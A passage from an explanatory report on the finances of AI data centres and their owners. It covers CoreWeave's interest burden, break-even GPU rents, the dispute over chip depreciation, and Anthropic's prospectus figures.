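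Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has no comparable cloud division. It builds data centres mainly for its own use, so any return has to come through its products, chiefly advertising. Herrera reports that Meta expects capital expenditure of up to $145 billion in 2026 and that its quarterly free cash flow has turned negative. If better AI helps Meta sell more advertisements, its accounts will show higher advertising revenue, but not how much of the increase came from the new machines. Meta also has no outside customers contracted to pay for the capacity if its own plans fall short.

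### How interest turns CoreWeave's operating profit into a loss

CoreWeave is easier to analyse, because nearly all of its business is renting out compute for AI. The table shows its results for the quarter to 30 September 2026, from revenue to net loss. The revenue, operating income, interest and net loss come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), and subtraction gives the other two lines.

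| | Amount | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3,661 million | $100 |
| Operating costs, including depreciation | −$3,454 million | −$94 |
| Operating income | $207 million | $6 |
| Net interest | −$846 million | −$23 |
| Tax and other items | −$70 million | −$2 |
| Net loss | −$709 million | −$19 |

CoreWeave had a margin of only 6% before interest, and its interest was four times its operating income. Microsoft has an operating income of $45.9 billion, but it expects interest and other non-operating items, excluding its OpenAI investment, to cost it only about $300 million net in the next quarter.

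CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Its interest for the quarter was equivalent to about 7.2% a year on that debt. The average rate was probably higher, because the company owed less earlier in the quarter and may have recorded some interest on unfinished projects as part of the cost of its assets.

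To become profitable, CoreWeave needs to earn much more from its machines as well as borrow at lower rates. Its quarterly operating income of $207 million would cover the interest on its $46.9 billion of debt only if the annual rate were below about 1.8%. At 4%, interest would be $469 million a quarter.

CoreWeave's revenue rose by 168% in a year, but its interest expense rose by 173%, so interest remained at about 23% of revenue. The company attributes the increase in interest mainly to larger borrowings. It expects interest expense of $1.05–1.15 billion in the fourth quarter, when it will be renting out more chips but also paying for more of them.

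CoreWeave's adjusted figures look better but do not change the result. The company forecasts adjusted operating income of $1.275–1.375 billion for 2026, which is less than the interest it should incur in the second half of the year alone, about $1.9–2.0 billion.

CoreWeave plans capital expenditure of $37–39 billion in 2026, almost three times its expected revenue of $13–13.3 billion. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft each spent between 38% and 49% of their revenue on capital expenditure in the latest quarter. They could quickly return to positive cash flow by cutting their building plans, as long as their older businesses held up. If CoreWeave made similar cuts, it would still owe interest on the debt it used to buy its existing chips.

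### CoreWeave's reply

CoreWeave tells its critics that its costs come before the revenue customers have already agreed to pay. The company has to find a site, arrange power, and buy and install chips before a customer can use them. Its backlog of contracted revenue grew from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion at the end of September, which is about nine years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A later section covers who these customers are and how firm their commitments are.

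The gap between contracted and working capacity supports part of this argument. CoreWeave had secured over 4.6 gigawatts of power but had only a little more than 1.7 gigawatts in use, so about 37% of its contracted power could earn money. The rest was probably costing far less than its full amount, since much of it would have had no chips installed yet, but a growing company always carries some costs for sites that have not opened.

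CoreWeave's margins have also begun to improve. In August, CoreWeave (2026) said that its larger scale had begun to raise operating profit in the second quarter. Its adjusted operating margin reached double digits in the third quarter, one quarter earlier than planned.

However, a backlog measures future revenue, so CoreWeave could still lose money on it. If the company earned its present 6% operating margin on the whole $132.5 billion, its operating profit would be about $7.5 billion. If interest costs stayed at their third-quarter level, they would use up that profit in a little over two years. The argument works only if margins rise substantially as sites open.

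Based on its own forecasts for the end of 2026, CoreWeave would need an operating margin of about 21% to break even before tax and other items, compared with 6% now. The company expects to end the year with run-rate revenue of $20–21 billion. Interest at the rate forecast for the fourth quarter would be about $4.4 billion a year, or 21% of that revenue. The required margin would rise if CoreWeave borrowed more and fall if its revenue grew faster on the same debt. AWS and Google Cloud have margins above 21%, but they also sell software and older services that may be more profitable than renting out AI chips.

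Delays lengthen the time between spending money and receiving revenue. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered that year's revenue forecast because a company building one of its data centres had fallen behind schedule. It also cut planned capital expenditure from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. Fortune (2025) reports that the affected customer accepted a later schedule and that the contract kept its full value, so the revenue was postponed rather than lost.

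Customers are now paying for more of the construction in advance. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over three months. If it used that money instead of borrowing at 7.2%, it would save about $650 million a year in interest, but it would have less cash to collect when it delivered the service. Intrator expects most of the money CoreWeave needs for 2027 to come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as NVIDIA (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

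The company also says it will not issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 while rates stay at their current level. Instead, it is preparing a loan backed by customer contracts. The rate discussed in early talks is 7–7.5%, which Dina describes as about half the rate on the company's riskier bonds. That is close to the 7.2% average calculated above, so the loan would keep the average from rising quickly but would do little to lower it.

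### Oracle and Nebius

Oracle falls between the hyperscalers and CoreWeave. Its long-established database software business earns profits that can help pay for data centres and interest. But that business is much smaller than Google's advertising or Microsoft's software, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to expand its cloud. In its financial year to May 2025, Oracle made an operating profit, but its free cash flow was already slightly negative.

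Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, has a business closer to CoreWeave's but started with different funding. It is what remained of the parent company of the Russian search engine Yandex after the parent sold its Russian operations in 2024. The sale gave it cash to start building, so interest was a smaller burden at first. It has since raised more by selling shares and convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. Nebius has no older business on the scale of Oracle's to support it if customers arrive late.

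### What decides whether an owner makes money

The invented cloud company described earlier helps to separate the causes. It bought $300 of servers, expected them to last five years and rented them out for $140 a year. The table changes one or two conditions at a time.

| Case | Revenue | Power and upkeep | Depreciation | Interest | Profit before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner pays with its own cash | $140 | $30 | $60 | $0 | $50 |
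| Owner borrows at 10% | $140 | $30 | $60 | $30 | $20 |
| Owner borrows at 10% and opens six months late | $70 | $15 | $30 | $30 | −$5 |
| Sixth year, debt repaid, rent down by half | $70 | $30 | $0 | $0 | $40 |

Shareholders could have used the cash from an owner's other businesses elsewhere, but the accounts record no charge for it. Part of the difference between CoreWeave's result and Amazon's therefore comes from who provides the money and how the accounts treat it. Operating margins exclude that effect, and CoreWeave's is still far lower, at 6% against 39%.

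The late opening turns a profit into a loss because the company owes interest from the day it borrows but earns no rent until the site works. Accounting rules can reduce the reported loss by letting the owner add interest during construction to the cost of the asset. The owner still has to pay the lender, and the added interest appears in the accounts later as depreciation. This effect is largest for a company growing as fast as CoreWeave, whose active power has doubled since the start of 2026.

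In the last case, the servers earn a 57% margin at half the original rent because the owner has fully depreciated them. A cloud company with many old but useful machines can therefore report a higher margin than one whose equipment is nearly all new. AWS has been buying servers for about two decades, whereas most of CoreWeave's are recent. This advantage disappears if AI chips become worthless before their sixth year. How long they stay useful is the main uncertainty in a single data centre's finances.

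Profits from other businesses let an owner wait longer for a new data centre to earn money. Alphabet earned about $29.5 billion of operating income outside its cloud division in the quarter, almost 35 times CoreWeave's interest bill. It could leave a new site empty for months without missing a payment. This depends on its older businesses continuing to do well, and growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third.

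## Whether one data centre earns back its cost

A company's accounts combine data centres that opened years ago with others that have yet to earn anything, so outside analysts model a new one separately to judge whether it will earn back its cost. They add up the cost of building and running it, then calculate the hourly rent each chip must earn to cover that cost. At 2026 prices, a new NVIDIA chip needs to earn about $3.60 an hour for five years, and short-term rents in November were about three times as high. The main uncertainty is how long a chip can earn enough, which is also the subject of a dispute over whether the owners overstate their profits.

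### The break-even rent

Suppose a chip earns the same amount A each year after running costs, for n years, and that the lenders and shareholders who paid for it need a return of r a year. The chip breaks even if those yearly amounts, discounted at the rate r, add up to its full cost C:

C = A/(1 + r) + A/(1 + r)^2 + … + A/(1 + r)^n = A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Solving for A gives the yearly payment on a loan of C repaid over n years. The rent also has to cover O, the yearly cost of space, power and upkeep. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and customers pay for only a share u of them, so the break-even rent per hour is:

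P = (C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) + O) / (8,760 × u)

Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) gives recent inputs from purchase orders for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips. The rack costs just under $5.0 million, or $5.68 million once it is installed and connected. Space in another company's data centre costs about $318,000 a year. C is therefore about $78,900 per chip, and O is about $4,400 per chip a year. O includes the cost of the building as rent because the rack's owner does not own the building.

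With a 10% cost of capital and a five-year life, the loan payment is about $20,800 a year and the total cost is about $25,200 a year. If customers rent the chip for 80% of the year, or 7,008 hours, the break-even rent is $3.60 an hour. The table shows the break-even rent under other assumptions.

| Cost of capital | Useful life | Share of hours rented | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
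| 0% | 5 years | 80% | $2.88 |
| 10% | 6 years | 80% | $3.21 |
| 10% | 5 years | 80% | $3.60 |
| 16% | 5 years | 80% | $4.07 |
| 10% | 5 years | 60% | $4.80 |
| 10% | 3 years | 80% | $5.16 |

The first row matches Data Gravity's result, which includes no return on the money invested in the rack. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar formula that also omits this return. Leaving out a 10% return understates the break-even rent by 20%.

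Cutting the assumed life from five years to three adds $1.56 to the break-even rent under Data Gravity's inputs, while a fall in the share of hours rented from 80% to 60% adds $1.20. These figures don't support Data Gravity's argument that the share of hours rented matters more over the range in dispute.

The research group Epoch AI models a hyperscaler's whole data centre, with one gigawatt of computing equipment in the older GB200 version of the same rack. The site would cost about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That would rise to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasts seven. At roughly 135 kilowatts a rack, a gigawatt powers about 530,000 chips, so the $8.5 billion comes to about $2.30 per chip for each rented hour if 80% of hours are rented.

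Much of the gap between $2.30 and $3.60 comes from the price of the hardware. SemiAnalysis put the full cost of a GB200 rack at about $3.9 million for a typical hyperscaler, against $5.68 million for Data Gravity's small orders of the newer model. Epoch AI also spreads the cost of the building over more years than the cost of the servers. In its model, each $100 spent on servers adds $24 to annual costs, while each $100 spent on the building adds $13.

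Electricity has less effect than the price of the chips. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, a gigawatt site spends about $1.3 billion a year on electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a fairly high price. If Data Gravity's $318,000 for space does not include electricity, adding it at the average American industrial price would raise the $3.60 by about 21 cents.

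### What new and old chips rent for

The table gives rents for five NVIDIA chips, from the A100, released in 2020, to the B300, the chip in the GB300 rack. The September prices come from the compute-trading platform Ornn, as reported by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The October prices are one provider's list rates, from Mills (2026), *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*. The November prices come from an index reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index's maker.

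| Chip | 7 September, trading platform | 8 October, list price | 28 November, implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | | $1.35–1.38 | |
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.73 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.56 | $3.62 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $6.75 | | $9.52 |
| B300 | | | $10.85 |

These prices are only a rough guide. The H200's November price is almost double one provider's list price seven weeks earlier, and it rose 14.7% in one week. Even for the widely traded H100, completed rentals in mid-October averaged $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised median may include offers that nobody accepts.

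At $10.85 an hour, a B300 rented for 80% of the year would bring in about $71,600 after running costs and pay for itself in a little over 13 months. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) similarly puts the payback period of a data centre at around one year at on-demand prices. With such a short payback period, the chip would earn back its cost whether it lasted three years or six.

Most owners probably earn much less than that. On-demand prices apply to short-term rentals, while large customers sign for years at lower rates. Data Gravity found GB200 chips listed at around $10.50 an hour and long-term deals "well below" that.

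CoreWeave's accounts suggest that it earns far less than $10.85 an hour on each chip. Its third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion came from about 1.7 gigawatts of working capacity, a rate of about $8.6 billion a year per gigawatt. If it earned close to $10.85 an hour on each chip, that rate would be several times higher. The rate almost equals the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model, but this is partly luck, because CoreWeave was adding capacity during the quarter, owns many older chips and may count power for cooling as well as for servers. Its low revenue per gigawatt helps explain how a company can rent out scarce chips and still fail to cover its interest.

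### The argument about useful lives

The assumed life of a chip also affects reported profit, since a longer life means less depreciation each year. Hyperscalers generally assume five or six years for their servers. In late 2025, Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the American housing collapse of 2008, called extending those lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that he expected chips to be obsolete in two or three years. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that he expected this because NVIDIA brings out a new generation every 12 to 18 months.

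Owners reply that customers still pay to use old chips, though owners have an interest in this being true. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes an interview in which an executive of an AI cloud says that some of its fully depreciated chips are still in use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

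The two sides often mean different things by the end of a chip's life. Brightman, a critic cited in Fortune (2026), treats a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. That is a sensible test for a company deciding whether to buy. But an owner can't recover the purchase price by switching a chip off, so it makes sense to keep it running while the rent exceeds the running costs, unless something better could use the same space and power. Depreciation depends on how long the owner expects to use the chip, so even a chip that was a bad purchase can be depreciated over six years.

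Chips rarely wear out within six years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from Delta, an American research computer, where operators replaced about 0.4% of A100s and 0.8% of H100s a year. A much higher figure of 9% comes from Meta's report of how often chip and memory faults interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model, but most such faults need only a restart. The Delta sample is small, with six replacements among about 1,000 chips, but even a rate several times higher would leave most chips working after six years.

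### What rents say about older chips

Critics worry about falls in rental prices like those of the H100, which NVIDIA launched in 2022. According to Zeoli, it rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, $4.77 by mid-2024 and $3.60 by early 2025. One-year contracts fell to $1.70 in October 2025, just before Burry made his accusation, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026.

Early buyers did well anyway. Zeoli follows an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out for 70% of the year at the market rates of the time. It earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. Discounted at 10% a year, the two years' earnings are worth about $44,300, so the owner would have made a profit even if the chip had then become worthless.

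A later buyer had a much smaller margin. SemiAnalysis put the full cost of an eight-chip H100 server at about $250,000 in 2025, or $31,250 a chip. With a 10% cost of capital, 80% of hours rented and Zeoli's running cost of $0.40 an hour, the break-even rent is $1.58 an hour per chip for a five-year life and $2.19 for a three-year life. An older SemiAnalysis model, which assumes borrowing at 13%, gives a similar $1.525. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70, a buyer could expect to barely make money over five years of steady rent and to lose money over three.

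The A100 is old enough to test the full working life that owners assume. Amazon's cloud rented it out for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 the price had fallen about 18% a year to $1.02–1.58. That is still more than twice the $0.40 hourly running cost. CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. This is strong evidence against a working life of two or three years, because a customer has agreed to pay for chips whose design will be nine years old by then.

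NVIDIA's older H100 chips still rent for nearly $3 an hour, even though its newer Blackwell chips are in wide use. *AI Chip Lifespans*, an analysis from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), had predicted that once Blackwell was widely available, running H100s where power is scarce would become "untenable at any rental price".

Part of the reason is that owners can't easily replace old hardware with new. A GB300 rack draws about ten times the power of a conventional rack and needs liquid cooling, so many older buildings can't house it. Older chips are also good enough for plenty of work. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create lasting demand for old hardware because users can run them cheaply on it. Ornn sells price data to people who trade compute, so it benefits from interest in this market, but the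 rents are consistent with its argument.

But current rents reflect a shortage, so they don't show what a data centre would earn if chips were plentiful. H100 rents on Ornn's platform rose by 22% in the month to 7 September, which 정 links to companies that could not get enough newer chips. Colette Kress of NVIDIA told investors in August that she expected supply to remain a constraint until at least the end of the company's 2028 financial year. Duprey points out that large deliveries of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems could end the shortage sooner and weaken demand for older chips. Rents from October 2025 are a better guide to earnings when chips are easier to get. They covered the cost of running an H100 but left little or no profit for someone who had just bought one.

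### Why resale prices point both ways

Second-hand prices look much worse for the owners. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running AI models on discarded chips, found that an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory sold on eBay for about $1,900 in March 2026, 84% below its launch price of about $12,000. The older V100 had fallen by 99.4%, to $60.

Those falls do not by themselves contradict a six-year life. An A100 bought at launch would have been almost six years old in March 2026 and on its owner's books at a few hundred dollars, less than the eBay price. But an A100 bought at the same price in March 2023 would still have been on the books at about $6,000, three times what it would fetch.

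But eBay prices probably understate what an installed chip is worth to its owner. At an hourly rent of $1.35 and an hourly running cost of $0.40, an A100 rented out 80% of the time earns about $6,700 a year after running costs. If anyone could buy one for $1,900 and rent it out on those terms, it would pay for itself in under four months, and buyers would quickly bid up the price. A loose chip is worth less than one in a working data centre because its buyer still needs a server, power, cooling, a network and customers. Princeton CITP makes a similar point and adds that the companies able to use second-hand chips are largely the same ones that would be selling them.

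Dealers ask four times as much as eBay sellers for the same chip. Hashrate Index lists refurbished 40-gigabyte A100s from about $7,800. For the H100, IntuitionLabs warns that a commonly quoted price range comes from supplier and broker quotes, not completed sales. Resale prices are therefore weaker evidence than rents, but they do suggest that an owner forced to sell quickly would recover little.

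### What the owners changed in their accounts

Large technology companies have mostly increased the number of years they assume their servers will last. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), Amazon went from three years to four in January 2020, later to five, and then to six in 2024. *The Useful Life Question* describes Alphabet's change from four years to six in 2023, and Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* covers Meta's changes. The table shows the three recent changes whose effect on profit has been published. Its Amazon figure comes from a separate comparison by Hudson Labs.

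| Company | Change in assumed life | Took effect | Effect on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years | 2023 | $3.9 billion lower |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | January 2025 | $2.92 billion lower |
| Amazon | 6 to 5 years, for some equipment | January 2025 | $1.4 billion higher |

Amazon's reversal partly supports the critics. The company attributed it to the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". It also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early. But it chose five years, well above Burry's two or three, and only for part of its equipment. Most of the earlier extensions drew on experience with ordinary servers, so they are weak evidence about AI chips.

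Meta lengthened the useful life it assumes for its servers in the same month that Amazon shortened its own, which some commentators took as proof that companies choose these numbers to suit their profits. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, disagrees. Under the accounting rules, a useful life is the period for which a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies with different plans can properly give the same server different lives. A company that assumes too long a life must also record an extra charge later, or a loss when it retires the equipment. These arguments are a fair defence against the accusation of fraud, but they do not show that Meta's estimate of 5.5 years is right.

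The hyperscalers would remain profitable even if Burry's estimate of $176 billion, or about $59 billion a year, is correct. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet together earned about $115 billion in operating income in the latest quarter. At that rate, the correction would reduce their annual operating income by about 13%, or less if Meta and Oracle bore part of it.

CoreWeave is far more exposed to a shorter equipment life. It assumes its equipment lasts six years, and it keeps only $6 of operating income from each $100 of revenue. A four-year life would raise annual depreciation by half. That would wipe out the operating income even if depreciation were now only $12 of each $100 of revenue, and it is probably much more because the company owns so many chips.

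### How a correct life can still flatter profit

Zeoli thinks six years is a reasonable period for depreciating a chip, and that the problem is charging the same amount every year. The H100 he considers costs $40,000, so its owner deducts $6,667 a year. That was 21% of the cash the chip earned in its first year, and he expects it to be 56% in the sixth, when rents are lower. The total charge is correct, but spreading it equally makes the chip look very profitable when new and much less so later.

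The two effects would cancel out in a fleet with equal numbers of old and new chips, but owners have been buying so fast that most of their chips are new. In Zeoli's model, depreciation takes 40% of a fleet's cash earnings when the fleet is not growing and 31% when it grows by half each year. Owners would therefore lose about nine points of margin if they stopped expanding. The effect depends on how fast rents fall. Zeoli's example starts with the unusually high rents of 2023, so the effect may be smaller for chips bought since. Some lenders already assume that chips lose value early. Loans backed by chips usually require repayment within three to five years.

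Cooper finds a different problem in the American rules, which do not require companies to depreciate the parts of a large asset separately. Suppose a company spends $70 on chips that last four years and $30 on cabling and cooling that last ten. If it depreciated them separately, it would record an expense of $20.50 in each of the first four years. If it used a single schedule based on their cost-weighted average life of 5.8 years, it would record about $17.20 a year, so its early profits would look higher.

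Companies also do not revise past profits when they change an estimate. If a $60 server is expected to last six years, its owner deducts $10 a year from profit. If the owner decides after three years that the server has only one year of use left, it deducts the remaining $30 in the fourth year. The accounts can therefore look healthy until the estimate changes.

Accounting rules also don't force a company to recognise a disappointing investment early. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) explains that American companies write down equipment only if the total cash they expect from it, not discounted for time, is less than its value on the books. Equipment valued at $40 million that should bring in $41 million over the next four years would not be written down, even though investors could earn far more elsewhere. Rajgopal concludes that the fact that old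 chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays.

### What the models leave out

The break-even formula assumes a steady rent, which no AI chip has had so far. If the GB300 chip's rent fell by 18% a year, as the A100's did, the owner would need to start at $4.96 an hour instead of $3.60 to earn 10% over five years. The rent would fall to $2.24 by the fifth year. The owner can avoid some of this risk by signing a five-year contract at a fixed price, as long as the customer can keep paying.

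Delays also raise the break-even rent, to about $4.02 if the chip waits six months for power and then has only four and a half years of useful life left. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) adds the cost of idle chips to the price of electricity. In one case with 24,000 chips, the effective price rose from $0.62 to $1.85 per kilowatt-hour as the assumed cost of an idle chip rose from $1 to $4 an hour. Varying the price of natural gas widely moved the effective price only between $1.14 and $1.25. An owner may therefore do better to pay a high price for power now than to wait for cheap power.

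Data Gravity's inputs leave out storage and the main switches that connect racks. Both the inputs and the formula also leave out sales staff, software and tax on profits. All of these raise the rent an owner needs. Resale value lowers it slightly. Selling the chip for 10% of its cost after five years would reduce the break-even rent by about 18 cents.

The formula can estimate the hourly cost of computing for a company that uses its own chips, such as Meta, but the company charges no rent to compare with that cost. For chips rented to outside customers, the formula's biggest omission is the effect of new supply on rents. Each new site can look profitable at today's prices, but if enough open together, rents will fall for all of them.

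## What frontier developers' published accounts show

Much of the rent on AI chips comes from a few frontier developers, so the value of a data centre depends partly on whether they can keep paying. Until Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, the public knew about the company's finances mainly from leaks. The prospectus and an amendment of 2 November are the fullest public accounts of any frontier developer, and they show that Anthropic was close to breaking even. In the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about $4 on every $100 of sales.

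### Anthropic's results since 2023

Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). In 2025 it spent $12.65 billion in total, including $7.33 billion on compute ($1.60 for every dollar of revenue). Its operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025. Dina reports that Reuters took these cost figures from a confidential draft of the prospectus. The net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, mostly from the accounting charge mentioned earlier.

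However, Anthropic's operating loss was already shrinking relative to revenue, from $772 for every $100 of revenue in 2024 to $176 in 2025. The table shows the first three quarters of 2026.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Other operating costs | $3.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $7.6 billion |
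| Operating income | −$1,667 million | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

According to the filings, Anthropic lost $693 million in the first half of the year but made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have lost $1,667 million in the first quarter.

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, as Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion from the previous quarter, while total costs, including compute, rose by only about $4.2 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose by another $5.4 billion, but costs rose by $6.9 billion.

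The 2026 quarters are unaudited, and Anthropic's November amendment, *S-1/A-1*, warns on its cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

### From an $80.7 billion loss to a $1.62 billion profit

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion and an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026. The table shows the steps between the two figures. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports the two large charges, and the other adjustments are calculated by subtraction.

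| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net loss | −$80.75 billion |
| Add back the rise in value of convertible notes and similar financing | +$72.4 billion |
| Add back other non-cash charges on financial instruments | +$8.7 billion |
| Take out other income, less tax | −$1.1 billion |
| Operating loss | −$0.69 billion |
| Add back pay in shares and non-cash donations | +$2.3 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.62 billion |

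A convertible note is a loan that the lender expects to exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a start-up $100 through a note that will turn into one share, when a share is worth $100. If the share price rises to $300, the start-up has to show the note as a debt of $300 and record a loss of $200. It owes no extra cash, because it will still hand over just one share. When the investor exchanges the note for the share, the debt disappears from the accounts.

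Anthropic's charge of $72.4 billion works in much the same way. It grew because investors thought the company was worth more, so better prospects produced a bigger loss. Earlier shareholders would have kept a larger part of the company if it had waited to sell the shares at the higher price, but the charge has nothing to do with the cost of training or running models. The same effect dominated the third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

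The two charges on financial instruments add up to slightly more than the net loss. Assuming neither charge was part of its operating costs, Anthropic must therefore have had about $1.1 billion of other income after tax, probably mostly interest. The company held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $65 billion in late May, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

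The last step in the table is more open to dispute. Pay in shares uses no cash, but it reduces the other owners' stakes, and without it Anthropic would presumably have to offer higher salaries. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.71 billion on staff in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion in shares. An adjusted profit that leaves out nearly two-thirds of spending on staff is a poor measure of whether customers are covering the company's costs.

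The argument for leaving out the donations is stronger. Anthropic adds to its employees' charitable gifts, which resulted in $2.0 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter. The company could end the programme without losing customers, although some employees might see it as part of their pay.

The amended filing gives an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter, replacing the 11% that the press reported in October. The higher figure is consistent with the rest of the accounts, since adding back $2.0 billion of donations and $1.1 billion of share-based pay to the $567 million operating loss gives an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

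### Cash flow and rented computers

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Its capital expenditure was $482 million, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion.

Anthropic's cash flow was much better than its operating income mainly because of non-cash costs. The adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion already excludes the largest of these. If the $1.1 billion of other income also arrived as cash, the two together explain about $2.7 billion of the $3.93 billion in cash flow. Most of the remaining $1.2 billion or so probably came from depreciation and the timing of payments. Franzen reports that Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to when customers paid and when it paid its suppliers. Paying a bill in July instead of June improves cash flow in the first half of the year and worsens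 it in the second. Payment timing and interest on money raised from investors are both poor signs of whether selling AI makes money.

Anthropic's capital expenditure was small because it mostly rents its computers. It spent 3% of its revenue on long-lived assets, while Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet each spent 38% or more in their latest quarter. The cloud companies pay for the chips upfront, and Anthropic pays them back over time through its compute bill, which is an operating cost.

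The invented cloud company from earlier needed $300 of servers to earn $140 a year in rent. At that ratio, Anthropic's first-half compute bill of $8.95 billion would cover six months' rent on about $38 billion of servers. If Anthropic had bought those servers at the start of the year, it would have had about $5.8 billion of depreciation and upkeep instead of the rent, and its operating loss of $0.7 billion would have become a profit of about $2.5 billion. Its free cash flow would have gone from an inflow of $3.45 billion to an outflow of about $28 billion. The real numbers would differ, but a developer that rents will generally show better cash flow and lower operating income than one that buys.

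Anthropic is starting to buy more of its own equipment, under what Tully describes as a "hybrid" approach in which it sometimes buys the chips and equips data centres that others operate for it. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so these purchases could raise capital expenditure far above $482 million. Where Anthropic leases the chips instead, much of the cost could stay out of capital expenditure, as with Microsoft's finance leases. Free cash flow in 2026 is therefore a weak guide to free cash flow in 2027.

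### Revenue for each dollar of compute

Anthropic publishes the ratio of its revenue to its spending on compute, which it calls compute efficiency. The ratio was a little under 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025, so the company spent more on compute than it took in. It rose to about 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.08 in the second, then fell to 1.72 in the third. Spending on compute therefore equaled 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third.

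Anthropic can have a ratio above 1 and still lose money, because it also has to pay for staff, sales and everything else. Those other costs, including the donations, were about 45% of revenue in the third quarter. To break even, Anthropic had to keep compute spending below 55% of revenue, which means a ratio of at least 1.8.

The ratio also differs from a gross margin because it counts compute for research as well as for serving customers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the first-half compute bill went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Dina (2026) points out in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* that the 80% margin that circulated before the filing looks so high because it excludes training costs. Including research makes the ratio harder to inflate through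 bookkeeping, but Anthropic could still raise it quickly by training less, even if that hurt sales a year later.

Changes in the ratio can mislead for the same reason. Anthropic added about $3 of revenue for each extra dollar of compute between the first and second quarters, but only about $1.26 between the second and third. Some of the extra compute in the third quarter probably went into models that customers could not yet use, so the drop does not show that serving each customer had become less profitable.

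The ratio also depends on how Anthropic records sales through other companies. Nearly half of its revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half. If, for example, $2 billion of that was the marketplaces' share of sales that Anthropic had counted in full, counting only what it kept would lower its first-half ratio from 1.82 to 1.60. Operating income would stay the same, so it is the safer measure for comparing Anthropic with a developer that records such sales differently.

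### Why the third quarter fell back into loss

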